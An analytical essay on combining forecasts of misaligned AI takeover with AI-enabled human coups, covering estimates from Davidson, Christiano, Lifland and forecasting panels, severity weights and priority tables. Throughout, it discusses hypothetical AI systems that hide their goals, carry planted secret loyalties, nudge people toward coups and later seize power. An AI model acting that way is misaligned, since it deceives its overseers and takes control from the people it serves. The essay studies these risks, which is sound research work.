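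The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the second interview as *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*. According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put the risk of a US coup over the next 30 years at about 10%, compared with about 2% based on political trends alone. He gave no number for the next five years but wouldn't rule out a coup. He thought AI might automate AI research within three years, a few people might control superintelligence a year later, and a coup might follow a year after that. He didn't estimate the risk of AI takeover in this interview, so neither interview gives both risks with a time horizon.

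Davidson expects the danger to be concentrated in a short period, perhaps within a single four-year presidential term. He thinks the risk could almost disappear if society gets through that period with AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious orders. His probability for any particular five years therefore depends mainly on when he expects the period to begin. At a constant rate, his 10% over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years.

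Both coup figures are for the United States alone. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia because their leaders already hold so much power, although he says AI there might strengthen an existing autocracy more than overturn anything. AI takeover would be worldwide, so his two 10% estimates differ in geographical scope. His probability of a power grab somewhere in the world must be higher than 10%.

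### How far Davidson's two risks overlap

If Davidson's estimates are for the same period, the probability that at least one of the two events happens is between 10% and 20%. Both estimates would include a case he describes, in which a president wrongly believes the military's AI is aligned and uses it to stage a coup, and the AI later replaces him. If a quarter of coups ended this way, the probability of at least one event would be 17.5%. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he also said it was very plausible that a misaligned AI would nudge an ambitious person towards a coup and carry it out in a way that let the AI take power later. But he doubts that manipulation would be the main cause, since plenty of heads of state and chief executives already want more power.

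Filan suggested that the risk of misalignment might deter people from using AI to seize power. A company that manages to plant a secret loyalty in an AI has learned that an AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the AI is also hiding goals of its own. Even an executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be taking a 5% chance of handing the world to it, and people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives, so they may not want to take that risk.

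Davidson wasn't persuaded, because a company could keep some tests that it never trained the AI to pass, and a company that had already decided to release the model despite a 5% risk of misalignment might not think the planted loyalty added much risk. He did accept that a plotter would need to get the AI into the armed forces before rival companies' systems arrived, and that people who worry about misalignment would hesitate to do that.

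So h probably falls as plotters become more worried about misalignment, whether or not they are right to worry. Davidson has not put a number on this effect. But his coup estimate may already include some of it, because one obstacle he listed for the final 40% step was the plotters' need to be confident that the AI isn't secretly misaligned.

### Other people who give more than one figure

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of society bit by bit. In an undated online discussion of it, one commenter gave about 40% for an outcome in the general area of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. The commenter gave 20% for scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals, and about 10% for scheming that leads to a direct takeover despite countermeasures. The 40% is a poor estimate of the risk of a power grab because it includes futures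 where nobody seizes power and perhaps some where AI systems end up in charge.

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 22% probability of an AI takeover. If all of those takeovers happen within the ten years, 24% is left for every other kind of irreversible failure, including power grabs, so his h is at most 24/78, or about 31%. However, he attributed only 15 of the 22 points to AI that humans build directly. If some of the other takeovers happen after the ten years, more than 24% is left for other failures.

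Lifland's 2026 estimates for the plans in *AI 2040* allow a similar calculation. Power grabs make up an unspecified part of the share of futures that are neither great nor under misaligned AI. The last column of the table below applies the bounds on total risk to each person's figures.

| Who | Misaligned takeover | Power grab | Period | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, August 2025 | About 10% | About 10%, US only | Not stated | 10–20% |
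| Anonymous commenter, undated | About 10% | About 40%, including gradual loss of control | Not stated | 40–50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | At most 24% | Ten years after powerful AI | 22–46% |
| Lifland, 2026, Plan D | 75% | At most 15% | One-year takeoff | 75–90% |
| Lifland, 2026, Plan A | 28% | At most 30% | Six-year takeoff | 28–58% |

Estimates of misaligned takeover vary much more between rows than the width of most ranges would suggest. How the two risks are related hardly affects Lifland's total under Plan D, because misaligned takeover makes up most of it whatever he assumes. It could halve Davidson's total, because his estimates for the two risks are equal.

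### The Summit on Existential Security survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, the full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

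The organisers didn't ask for a breakdown by cause, and respondents read the question differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another thought permanent disempowerment quite likely but not necessarily bad. A third respondent got most of their probability from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. A permanent dictatorship would disempower nearly everyone, but a respondent could reasonably say that humanity was still in control because the dictator is human. The median of 25% could therefore be an estimate of m, of the total from both risks, or of something broader.

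The organisers also asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to each risk, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, but answers differed by when respondents expected artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this risk, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

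Nobody can convert these scores into m and h. A respondent might think misaligned takeover is three times as likely as a power grab and still want the next grant to go to research on power grabs, because few people work on them. One respondent wrote that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for holding particular beliefs. He added that well-known people in the community had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority in memos on the summit's reading list. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the result as what leaders in the field thought. Kulveit guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also thought the −0.14 was unsurprising because the question was ambiguous.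 Someone who assumed a fixed budget had to give something a negative score, while someone who assumed a growing one could vote for everything.

The organiser who replied accepted that the event selects for people concerned about existential risk and that some talks and popular memos stressed human takeover. The organiser also accepted that some people answered after reading those memos. But attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and many attendees had probably formed their views long before. The organiser also thought, without full data, that many had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

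Another commenter was less concerned about who was invited than about calling all of them leaders, since only a few people in each school of thought set its direction. The commenter listed five schools that differ from the summit's core, including pause supporters and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

Kulveit's objection weakens the +0.78 more than the 25%, because the memos he described argued for a change in priorities, which is what the resource question measured. The organisers could test the effect of the memos by comparing answers from before and after attendees had access to them, but the answers would still depend on who was invited. An older forecasting tournament gives some idea of how much the choice of people can matter. The middle 90% of estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from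 about one in a million to 37% among its domain experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions).

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has used such forecasts for several years. In the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive.

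The institute also developed conditional trees. Forecasters start with a distant outcome, look for earlier events that would change their estimate of it, and then estimate the outcome with and without each event. A question is more valuable if its answer is expected to change the forecast more. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a misaligned takeover and would move to 16% if a certain test failed and to 4% if it passed. If both results are equally likely, the expected change is 6 points. A test that would move the forecast only to 11% or 9% would be much less useful. The institute wrote a conditional tree for AI risk, but it doesn't appear to have put a human power grab and a misaligned takeover in the same tree.

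Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters about both AI catastrophe and authoritarianism under specified scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

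| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | Not reported | 15% |

For authoritarianism, the institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 2040. China and Russia do now. With no assumption about AI, the median forecast was still about two. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

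Rapid progress raises both forecasts, which is consistent with takeoff speed being a shared cause. Panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. Optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

These are the closest published figures to a conditional pair from one panel, but neither event matches m or h. People could cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by using AI as a weapon, and a country can become authoritarian on the index through ordinary political decline, with no AI-enabled seizure of power. The panel also did not estimate either event given that the other had or hadn't happened, and none of the other elicitations described here appears to have done so.

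Under rapid progress, the estimates are about 25% for authoritarianism by 2040 and 5% for catastrophe by 2050. Catastrophe by 2040 can't be more likely than catastrophe by 2050, so a forecaster with exactly those views would put the chance of at least one event by 2040 between about 25% and 30%.

### Why estimates from different people don't add up

The largest recent estimates of each risk from people who have studied it closely sum to about 45%. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the probability of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35% in a comment on the Summit survey, and Davidson put the probability of a coup at 10%.

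That sum has several faults. Shlegeris's figure covers ten years and Davidson's covers 30. At a constant rate, 10% over 30 years is only about 3.5% over ten, but it could be almost the full 10% if Davidson's dangerous period fell entirely within those ten years. Both figures also include coups that end in an AI takeover. Finally, Davidson thinks AI takeover is unlikely. If none of the coups in his estimate end in one, they all occur in the 90% of futures without a misaligned takeover, so his h, the chance of a coup given no takeover, is about 11%. Shlegeris's estimate leaves only 65% of futures without a takeover, and 11% of 65% is about 7%, so the total would be 42%. This assumes that h is the same under both views, but if Shlegeris is pessimistic because he expects a fast takeoff, h should be higher under his.

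If Davidson's figure already assumes that misaligned AI hasn't taken over, it equals h and doesn't need to be divided by 90%. His reasoning leaves this unclear, because he counted the risk of hidden misalignment as one of the things that could stop a plot. Multiplying his figure by 1 − m might therefore discount it for misalignment twice.

When estimates of the two risks are combined, definitions cause larger errors than arithmetic does. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts a takeover only if AI systems that egregiously defy their developer's intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power. This definition keeps the two risks separate. A FutureSearch forecast gives a 59% chance that AI will fall out of alignment with human needs and cause systemic damage by 2046, but its definition includes AI-enabled concentration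 of power and deliberate misuse, so adding a coup estimate to it would count coups twice.

Forecasts of deaths have the opposite problem, since they can miss both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. A reader objected that a typical AI takeover would not count, because the economy would be booming and the AI systems would probably keep some people alive. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Some takeovers might therefore kill few people, and a coup might kill hardly anyone.

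*My P(doom) is 17.42%* takes a weighted average of two estimates. The first, 42.22%, is the product of the author's own judgments on a series of claims about AI. The second, which gets 60% of the weight, is 0.88%, the median probability that superforecasters in the 2026 panel gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050. According to the article, some people use "doom" to include a stable dictatorship, whereas the panel's event requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Someone who includes dictatorship should therefore give the panel less weight than its forecasting record would otherwise deserve, because it answered a narrower question.

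Adding estimates from a single study can also be a mistake. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks separately. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which adds up to at least 180%. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* gives the threshold as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a single disaster could count under several risks. The scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* also includes authoritarian takeover among the severe harms that any of the risks might cause, not just power centralisation.

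### Questions that would give a joint estimate

A panel could supply usable inputs by answering four questions that all use the same date and definitions. The date below is an example.

1. What is the probability that, at the end of 2045, AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend will control humanity, with no realistic way for people to regain control? Include cases in which a human ruler seized power first and then lost it to the AI.
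2. Suppose that is not the case at the end of 2045. What is the probability that one person, or a group of at most a few dozen, will have used AI to seize power illegitimately in the country with the most advanced AI, and will still hold it?
3. Consider only futures in which such a person or group seizes power before the end of 2045. In what share of them will misaligned AI be in control by that date?
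4. How likely are slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, and what would your answers to questions 1 and 2 be in each case?

The answers to the first two questions are m and h. If a respondent gives 20% and 10%, the total is 28%, of which 8 points are futures under a human ruler. The third answer is used to work out how often power grabs succeed, including those that later end in AI takeover. If the third answer is a quarter, and rulers lose power only to AI, those 8 points are three-quarters of all the futures in which a power grab succeeded. Power grabs then succeed in 10.7% of futures, which is the number to compare with a coup estimate such as Davidson's. The other 2.7% ended in AI takeover and are already part of the 20%.

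The fourth question would show how much of the overlap comes from takeoff speed. A respondent's answers to it for slow and rapid progress should average out to their first two answers, though for question 2 the average has to give more weight to the scenario in which misaligned AI is less likely to take over. Respondents whose answers don't match could revise the one they trust least.

The organisers of such a survey would also have to publish each person's total, because the medians for each risk may not add up to the median total. Suppose three experts assign 30%, 10% and 5% of all futures to misaligned AI, and 5%, 10% and 30% to human rulers. Both medians are 10%, which add up to 20%, but the experts' own totals are 35%, 20% and 35%, so the median total is 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this kind of calculation, working out the share of all catastrophic risk that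 each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

Nobody will be able to score these answers for many years, so the panel should connect them to events that resolve sooner. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson suggests several indicators of coup risk: the gap between the leading labs and everyone else, how far governments and armed forces have automated their work, and whether outsiders can see how companies and officials use AI that designs weapons. Forecasters could say how their answers to questions 1 and 2 would change if, for example, one project were a year ahead of all others in 2030. The lead-size example implies that the first answer should fall and the second should rise. If both rose, that would be evidence against the shape of the curves in that example.

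## Relative severity and priorities

Total risk treats a misaligned takeover and a human power grab as equally bad. The severity weight, w, removes that assumption by counting a power grab as w times as bad. The expected harm is then

m + w(1 − m)h

When w is 1, expected harm equals total risk. In the example with fast and slow takeoffs, m averages 0.25 and power grabs occur in 0.1125 of futures, so expected harm is 0.25 + 0.1125w, or 0.261 if a power grab is a tenth as bad as a misaligned takeover and 0.475 if it is twice as bad.

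### What the weight compares

One way to measure how bad an outcome is would be the share of the future's value that it destroys, compared with a future in which neither event happens. If a future under misaligned AI keeps a share A of that value, and a future under a human ruler keeps a share R, then

w = (1 − R)/(1 − A)

A power grab is a tenth as bad as a misaligned AI takeover if the future keeps 90% of its value under the ruler and none under misaligned AI. In an online debate about the value lost to unaligned AI, one participant guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10 to 30% of the value that humans would, and another guessed about 15%. At 30%, a power grab can be at most 1.43 times as bad as a misaligned takeover (w = 1/0.7), unless the future under the ruler is worse than one with no value. If misaligned AI keeps none of the value, the limit is 1. So anyone who thinks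 a power grab is much worse must believe either that AI in control would produce substantial value, or that a human ruler might inflict suffering on a scale that makes extinction preferable.

When w is uncertain, a modeller should average the losses first and then divide. Suppose it is equally likely that misaligned AI destroys all value and a ruler destroys a tenth of it, or the other way round. The possible ratios are 0.1 and 10, which average about 5, but the expected loss from each risk is 55%, so w should be 1.

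### What a takeover reveals about whoever took over

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He first compares humans and AIs on average, arguing that people fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution rewarded selfishness when it was advantageous, and everyday life often still does. Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than a society can watch its members, and they deliberately reward the system for being kind and honest.

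That describes the chatbots of early 2025. Davidson expects later systems to learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software, which reward drives like finishing on time and using resources well. An AI that took over with those drives might waste large parts of the future, though he thinks the smaller amount of training in good behaviour would still help somewhat.

The values of the average AI matter less than those of an AI that would seize power, and seizing power is evidence of bad values. Davidson first imagines one distribution of values for humans and another for AI. The AI distribution has a better average but is much wider, because nobody knows what future systems will care about. If only agents with bad enough values take over, the AIs that do so would be worse rulers than the humans who do.

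He then says this isn't quite right. Whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to train that restraint into the system. It would be weaker evidence about the system's other values, which may be easier to instil.

In an invented example that illustrates how much this matters, each agent's values get a score. Human scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 3.

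| Who seizes power | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Agents whose values score below −1 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| Agents with the least restraint, where restraint and good values correlate at 0.3 in AI and 0.8 in humans | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| The same, but only one human in 1,000 would do it | −0.1 | −2.7 |

In the third row, as in the second, about 25% of AI systems and 16% of humans seize power. The AI becomes the worse ruler only if its correlation between restraint and good values exceeds about 0.58. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires this correlation to be weaker in AI systems than in people.

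His reasons for expecting bad human rulers fit the last row. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he thinks someone who would take over the world for a small group is probably self-obsessed and has "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, traits that developers will try not to encourage in AI. But he notes that cruel people often have practical reasons for cruelty, and a ruler with complete security and material abundance would have fewer of them.

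Davidson also gives competence a lot of weight. A human ruler might mishandle threats, binding commitments, or a technology that makes mass destruction easy. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable and should avoid such errors, but a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

### The replies to Davidson

Several replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong challenge the assumption that AI systems would have good values on average. One commenter argues that Davidson's argument works only if alignment is easy. The commenter thinks systems trained mostly to imitate human text, with a little feedback, might be easy to align, but expects alignment to be much harder now that developers have moved towards rewarding successful outcomes. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment would affect how bad a takeover is as well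 as how likely it is, and the commenter thought it would affect both.

If so, averaging over all possible worlds understates the harm of a takeover, because most takeovers happen in worlds where alignment is hard. For example, suppose easy and hard worlds are equally likely. In easy worlds, m is 0.1 and a takeover destroys half of the future's value, while in hard worlds, m is 0.4 and a takeover destroys all of it. Four-fifths of takeovers then happen in hard worlds, so the average takeover destroys 90% of the value, not the 75% found by averaging over all worlds.

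A sceptic also argued that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, citing a network that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Another participant replied that this shows AI systems may not care about what people tell them to care about, whereas Davidson's claim was that they will care about things people can understand. The sceptic agreed, but expected goals to become harder to understand as systems grow more complex, and admitted that this was an intuition without strong evidence. Even an AI with an understandable goal, such as filling the universe with measuring rulers, could govern terribly. Davidson's argument therefore also requires the AI's goals to be good by human standards.

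Good behaviour in training is only limited evidence that an AI has good goals, because an AI that hid bad goals would earn the same rewards. Others compared language models with people in economic games. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemma games, against 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up defecting. These models are several generations old. The participant who raised the experiments also pointed out that the models had nothing at stake, since they couldn't spend their winnings.

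One reader noted that others took the title to mean human takeover would be worse on average, although the title claims only that it might be. That reader thought the text suggested human takeover would be better on average, with significant uncertainty.

### Extinction and survival

The most common reason for a low w is that a human ruler would probably keep people alive. The sceptic argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many unintended AI goals could lead to extinction as a side effect. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, which fits this view.

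Someone who counts only deaths among people alive today can calculate w from such guesses. For example, if a power grab killed 5% of people on average, w would be 0.1. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, the same events could give a w near 1, if neither the AI nor the people who seized power would do anything worthwhile with that future. Two people who expect the same events can therefore disagree about w by a factor of ten.

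Another participant thought human rulers were unlikely to be so restrained. Past conquerors spared some people because they needed them, and nobody has ever had enough power to do without other people. This participant suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with machines he preferred. The sceptic replied that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people, even if it is only to see them cower. The other participant thought AI companions might satisfy those desires just as well.

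It is also uncertain how many people a misaligned AI would spare. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, species now face extinction when preserving them takes substantial resources, and farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing something people want. A superintelligent AI would have no such use for humanity, and so no practical reason to mistreat it. Keeping humanity alive would also take very little of the AI's resources, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. Another writer calls this a fallacy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight preference for saving Earth would act on it only if its other desires had diminishing returns or it valued variety for its own sake.

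### Whether human rule would last

As long as people survive, they have some chance of regaining control. A human ruler can die or have a change of heart, while an AI that took over might not. Most people's minds also work in ways that others understand. Davidson responded that a ruler would ask AI how to hold on to power, which could include defeating old age and assassins.

Forethought adds that a ruler with loyal AI could replace even the people who backed the coup.

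The two sides disagree about the chance of recovering from human rule, which a model could include. Suppose that permanent human rule would be as bad as misaligned AI, that nobody ever takes power back from misaligned AI, and that recovery from human rule restores everything. The weight w then equals the probability that human rule is permanent, so a weight of 0.1 requires a 90% chance of recovery. The history of dictators supports some optimism about recovery, but mostly because they died or lost their supporters, and AI could prevent both.

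The harm from a takeover also depends on how much of the world it covers. Davidson compares an AI and a human who each take over the world, but his 10% estimate for a coup covers only the United States. A ruler of one country leaves other countries free, at least at first, although Forethought suggests that a coup in whichever country leads in AI might be the best first step towards ruling the world. Multiplying Davidson's 10% by a weight for world rule would therefore overstate the harm, unless every such coup led to world rule. If, for illustration, 30% did, with a weight of 1, and the rest had a weight of 0.1, the average weight would be 0.37.

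### Whether a ruler might do better than the alternative

A more radical doubt is whether a coup would be worse than what would happen without one. In an online discussion, one side gave three reasons why it would be. Ruthless people are more likely to become dictators. Concentrated power removes public argument, which has helped moral views improve. And a single ruler has nobody to trade with, so people with different moral views can no longer strike bargains that would give each much of what they want.

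The other side found none of these arguments decisive. Winning power through AI might depend more on technical foresight than on a will to dominate, and the average person's values may not be a high standard. AI-written persuasion could degrade public debate whoever is in charge. A wise ruler could set up new institutions to improve their own moral judgement, while competition in a freer world might prevent people from thinking carefully about what they value.

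How much a ruler needs to achieve depends on how good the future would otherwise be. Forethought's *Better Futures* puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but the expected value of a surviving future below 10% of the best feasible value. Suppose an ordinary future is worth exactly 10% of the best feasible one and a future under misaligned AI is worth nothing. A ruler with a 5% chance of bringing about the best future, who otherwise achieves nothing, is worth half as much in expectation as an ordinary future, so w is 0.5. If that chance is 10%, w falls to 0. Misaligned AI could also have some chance of producing the best future. If it and the ruler each had a 5% chance, w would be 1.

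These calculations count what happens under a ruler only by its effect on long-run value. They leave out any wrong done to people by taking away their say. Including it would raise w for anyone who thinks it matters in itself.

### Cutting each risk by a fifth

Relative severity affects priorities because it changes how much each kind of work achieves. In the fast/slow example, cutting m by a fifth prevents misaligned takeovers in 0.05 of all futures but adds power grabs in 0.0125, so the gain is 0.05 − 0.0125w. Cutting h by a fifth lowers power grabs from 0.1125 to 0.09, for a gain of 0.0225w.

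| Severity weight, w | Gain from cutting m by a fifth | Gain from cutting h by a fifth | First gain divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.0225 | 1.7 |
| 1.43 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.6 |

If a power grab is as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, working on misalignment is slightly better than working to prevent power grabs. If a power grab is a tenth as bad, working on misalignment is much better. Preventing power grabs is better once they are more than 1.43 times as bad. At 4 times as bad, reducing the misalignment risk m has no net benefit, because the harm from the additional power grabs cancels the gain.

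The break-even weight of 1.43 is the average m divided by the average h (0.25/0.175). Both gains contain the same term for futures in which the two risks overlap, and that term cancels in the comparison, so the weight doesn't depend on how closely the two risks are related.

The table assumes that the takeovers prevented by alignment work are as bad as the average takeover. One reply to Davidson suggested that they are less bad, because alignment work is most likely to change the outcome in worlds where developers only just fail, and AI systems in those worlds are more likely to keep some human values. If the prevented takeovers are 70% as bad as the average one, the break-even weight in the example falls from 1.43 to 1. Work against power grabs might similarly stop the least determined plotters first, which would push the break-even weight back up.

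### Cost and neglectedness

Reducing m by a fifth and reducing h by a fifth are unlikely to cost the same, so the last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which the ranking reverses. At a weight of 0.1, preventing power grabs is the better choice only if reducing h by a fifth costs less than about 1/22 as much as reducing m by a fifth.

Forethought nonetheless argues that the case for working on coups is strong even at a weight of 0.1, because so few people do it. One commenter guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of power. If the resources needed to cut a risk by a given percentage rise in proportion to those already spent on it, cutting the risk of power grabs would take a tenth to a hundredth of the resources needed for misalignment. At a weight of 0.1,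 the required ratio is 22, so Forethought's claim could be right, but it would fail at the lower end of the commenter's range. At a weight of 0.2, a ratio of 11 would be enough.

The proportional rule could also be wrong. Perhaps few people work on preventing power grabs because there is less useful work to do, and a determined head of state might undo safeguards more easily than a company could undo good alignment research.

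A low weight on human takeover also makes side effects more important. Finnveden warned that anyone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover has to be careful about how preventing coups affects the probability of AI takeover. In the example, at a weight of 0.1, a measure that cuts h by a fifth has no net benefit if it also raises m by about 0.2 percentage points. At a weight of 1, m would have to rise by about 2.6 points to cancel the benefit.

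80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but gives its top rating to power-seeking AI systems. That order fits the first three rows of the table, although 80,000 Hours gives career advice and so considers how many people already work on a problem as well as how severe it is. The Summit survey, in which attendees wanted more resources for preventing human takeover, also reflects both considerations.

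### How severity changes the best lead

Severity also affects how far ahead the leading project should be. With the curves from the lead-size example, where u = e^(−L/12) for a lead of L months, the expected harm is

0.6w + (0.5 − 0.9w)u + 0.3wu²

which is lowest when u is 1.5 − 0.833/w, provided that this lies between 0 and 1.

| Severity weight, w | Best lead | Expected harm at that lead |
|---|---|---|
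| Below 0.56 | As long as possible | 0.6w |
| 0.6 | 26 months | 0.358 |
| 0.75 | 11 months | 0.416 |
| 1 | 4.9 months | 0.467 |
| 1.25 | 2.2 months | 0.490 |
| 1.5 | 3 weeks | 0.499 |
| Above 1.67 | None | 0.500 |

Someone who thinks a power grab is less than about half as bad as a misaligned takeover should want the leading project to have as long a lead as possible, while someone who thinks it is more than 1.67 times as bad should want no project to have a lead. The views described above, which range from a tenth as bad to somewhat worse, therefore support nearly every possible lead length.

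Misjudging w can greatly increase expected harm. If a planner assumes w is 0.1 and gives the leader the longest possible lead, but w is actually 2, the expected harm is 1.2, compared with 0.5 for no lead. If the planner assumes w is 2 and allows no lead, but w is actually 0.1, the expected harm is 0.5, compared with 0.06 for a very long lead.

### Disagreements about probability and severity

In both examples, w affects the choice in the same way as h. The ranking of the two cuts depends on whether m is larger than w × h. The best lead depends on w multiplied by the level at which h settles, so halving the severity of power grabs changes the best lead as much as halving that level. Two people can therefore recommend the same policy because one thinks power grabs are unlikely and the other thinks they are tolerable.

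The estimates collected earlier show how much of the disagreement about priorities comes from differences in probability alone. The next table gives the weight above which cutting h by a fifth is worth more than cutting m by a fifth, treating each person's figures as if they described a single kind of future.

| Estimates | m | h | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 10% | 11%, US coups only | 0.9 |
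| Shlegeris for m, Davidson for h | 35% | 11% | 3.2 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | At most 31% | At least 0.7 |
| Lifland, Plan D | 75% | At most 60% | At least 1.25 |
| Lifland, Plan A | 28% | At most 42% | At least 0.7 |

Given Davidson's probabilities, work on power grabs takes priority at any weight above 0.9. He leans towards a weight above 1, so he doesn't need neglectedness to reach that conclusion. Anyone with the second pair of estimates would have to think a power grab more than three times as bad as a misaligned takeover to agree. By the formula for w, that requires misaligned AI to keep more than two-thirds of the future's value, or human rule to be worse than no future at all. That person's ranking therefore probably depends on their disagreement with Davidson about the probability of misaligned takeover, rather than on any disagreement about values.

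*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* also relies on probability. It argues that sensible decisions by well-meaning people under ordinary economic incentives can concentrate power even without misaligned AI, and that this requires weaker conditions than a misaligned takeover. Even if that is right, it is weaker evidence about h than it appears, because much of this concentration would happen without anyone seizing power. A slow drift towards a few rich companies might also deserve a lower weight than a coup.

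The difficulty of alignment affects both m and w. People who expect alignment to be very hard tend to have a high m, and they also expect the AI that takes over to have worse values, which lowers w. Both beliefs favour work on misalignment, so evidence that alignment is easier than they thought could change their priorities by lowering m and raising w.

A survey that asked only which risk deserves more resources couldn't separate these factors. Respondents would also have to estimate what share of the future's value would survive under misaligned AI and what share under a human ruler.

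## Interventions that change both risks

Most real measures change both risks, so cutting one by a fifth while holding the other fixed is a convenient assumption. An audit that finds a loyalty planted in a model may also find a goal that arose by accident. Keeping a model secret for safety leaves a few insiders with the best AI. When a measure lowers m but raises h, or the reverse, the analysis has to determine how large the increase can be before the measure stops being worthwhile.

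### How much takeover risk coup prevention can add

Suppose a measure against coups cuts h by a fraction c and, as a side effect, raises m by δ. Expected harm stays the same when

δ = w(1 − m)ch / (1 − w(1 − c)h)

where w is the severity weight. The top of the fraction is the harm from the power grabs that the measure prevents. The bottom is slightly below 1 because some of the extra misaligned takeovers replace power grabs that would still have happened.

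With the invented numbers in the fast/slow example, the probability of a power grab averages 0.1125 and h averages 0.175. The formula can use these averages directly if m rises by the same number of percentage points in both kinds of takeoff. The table gives the rise in m, in percentage points, at which the measure breaks even.

| Severity weight, w | h falls by a tenth | h falls by a fifth | h falls by half |
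|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 13.6 |

Since m starts at 25%, a measure that cuts h by a fifth could make misaligned takeover about a tenth more likely and still break even at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.1, it could make takeover only about 1% more likely. No forecaster could detect a change that small, so anyone who uses a weight of 0.1 has to be confident that the measure doesn't make misaligned takeover more likely at all.

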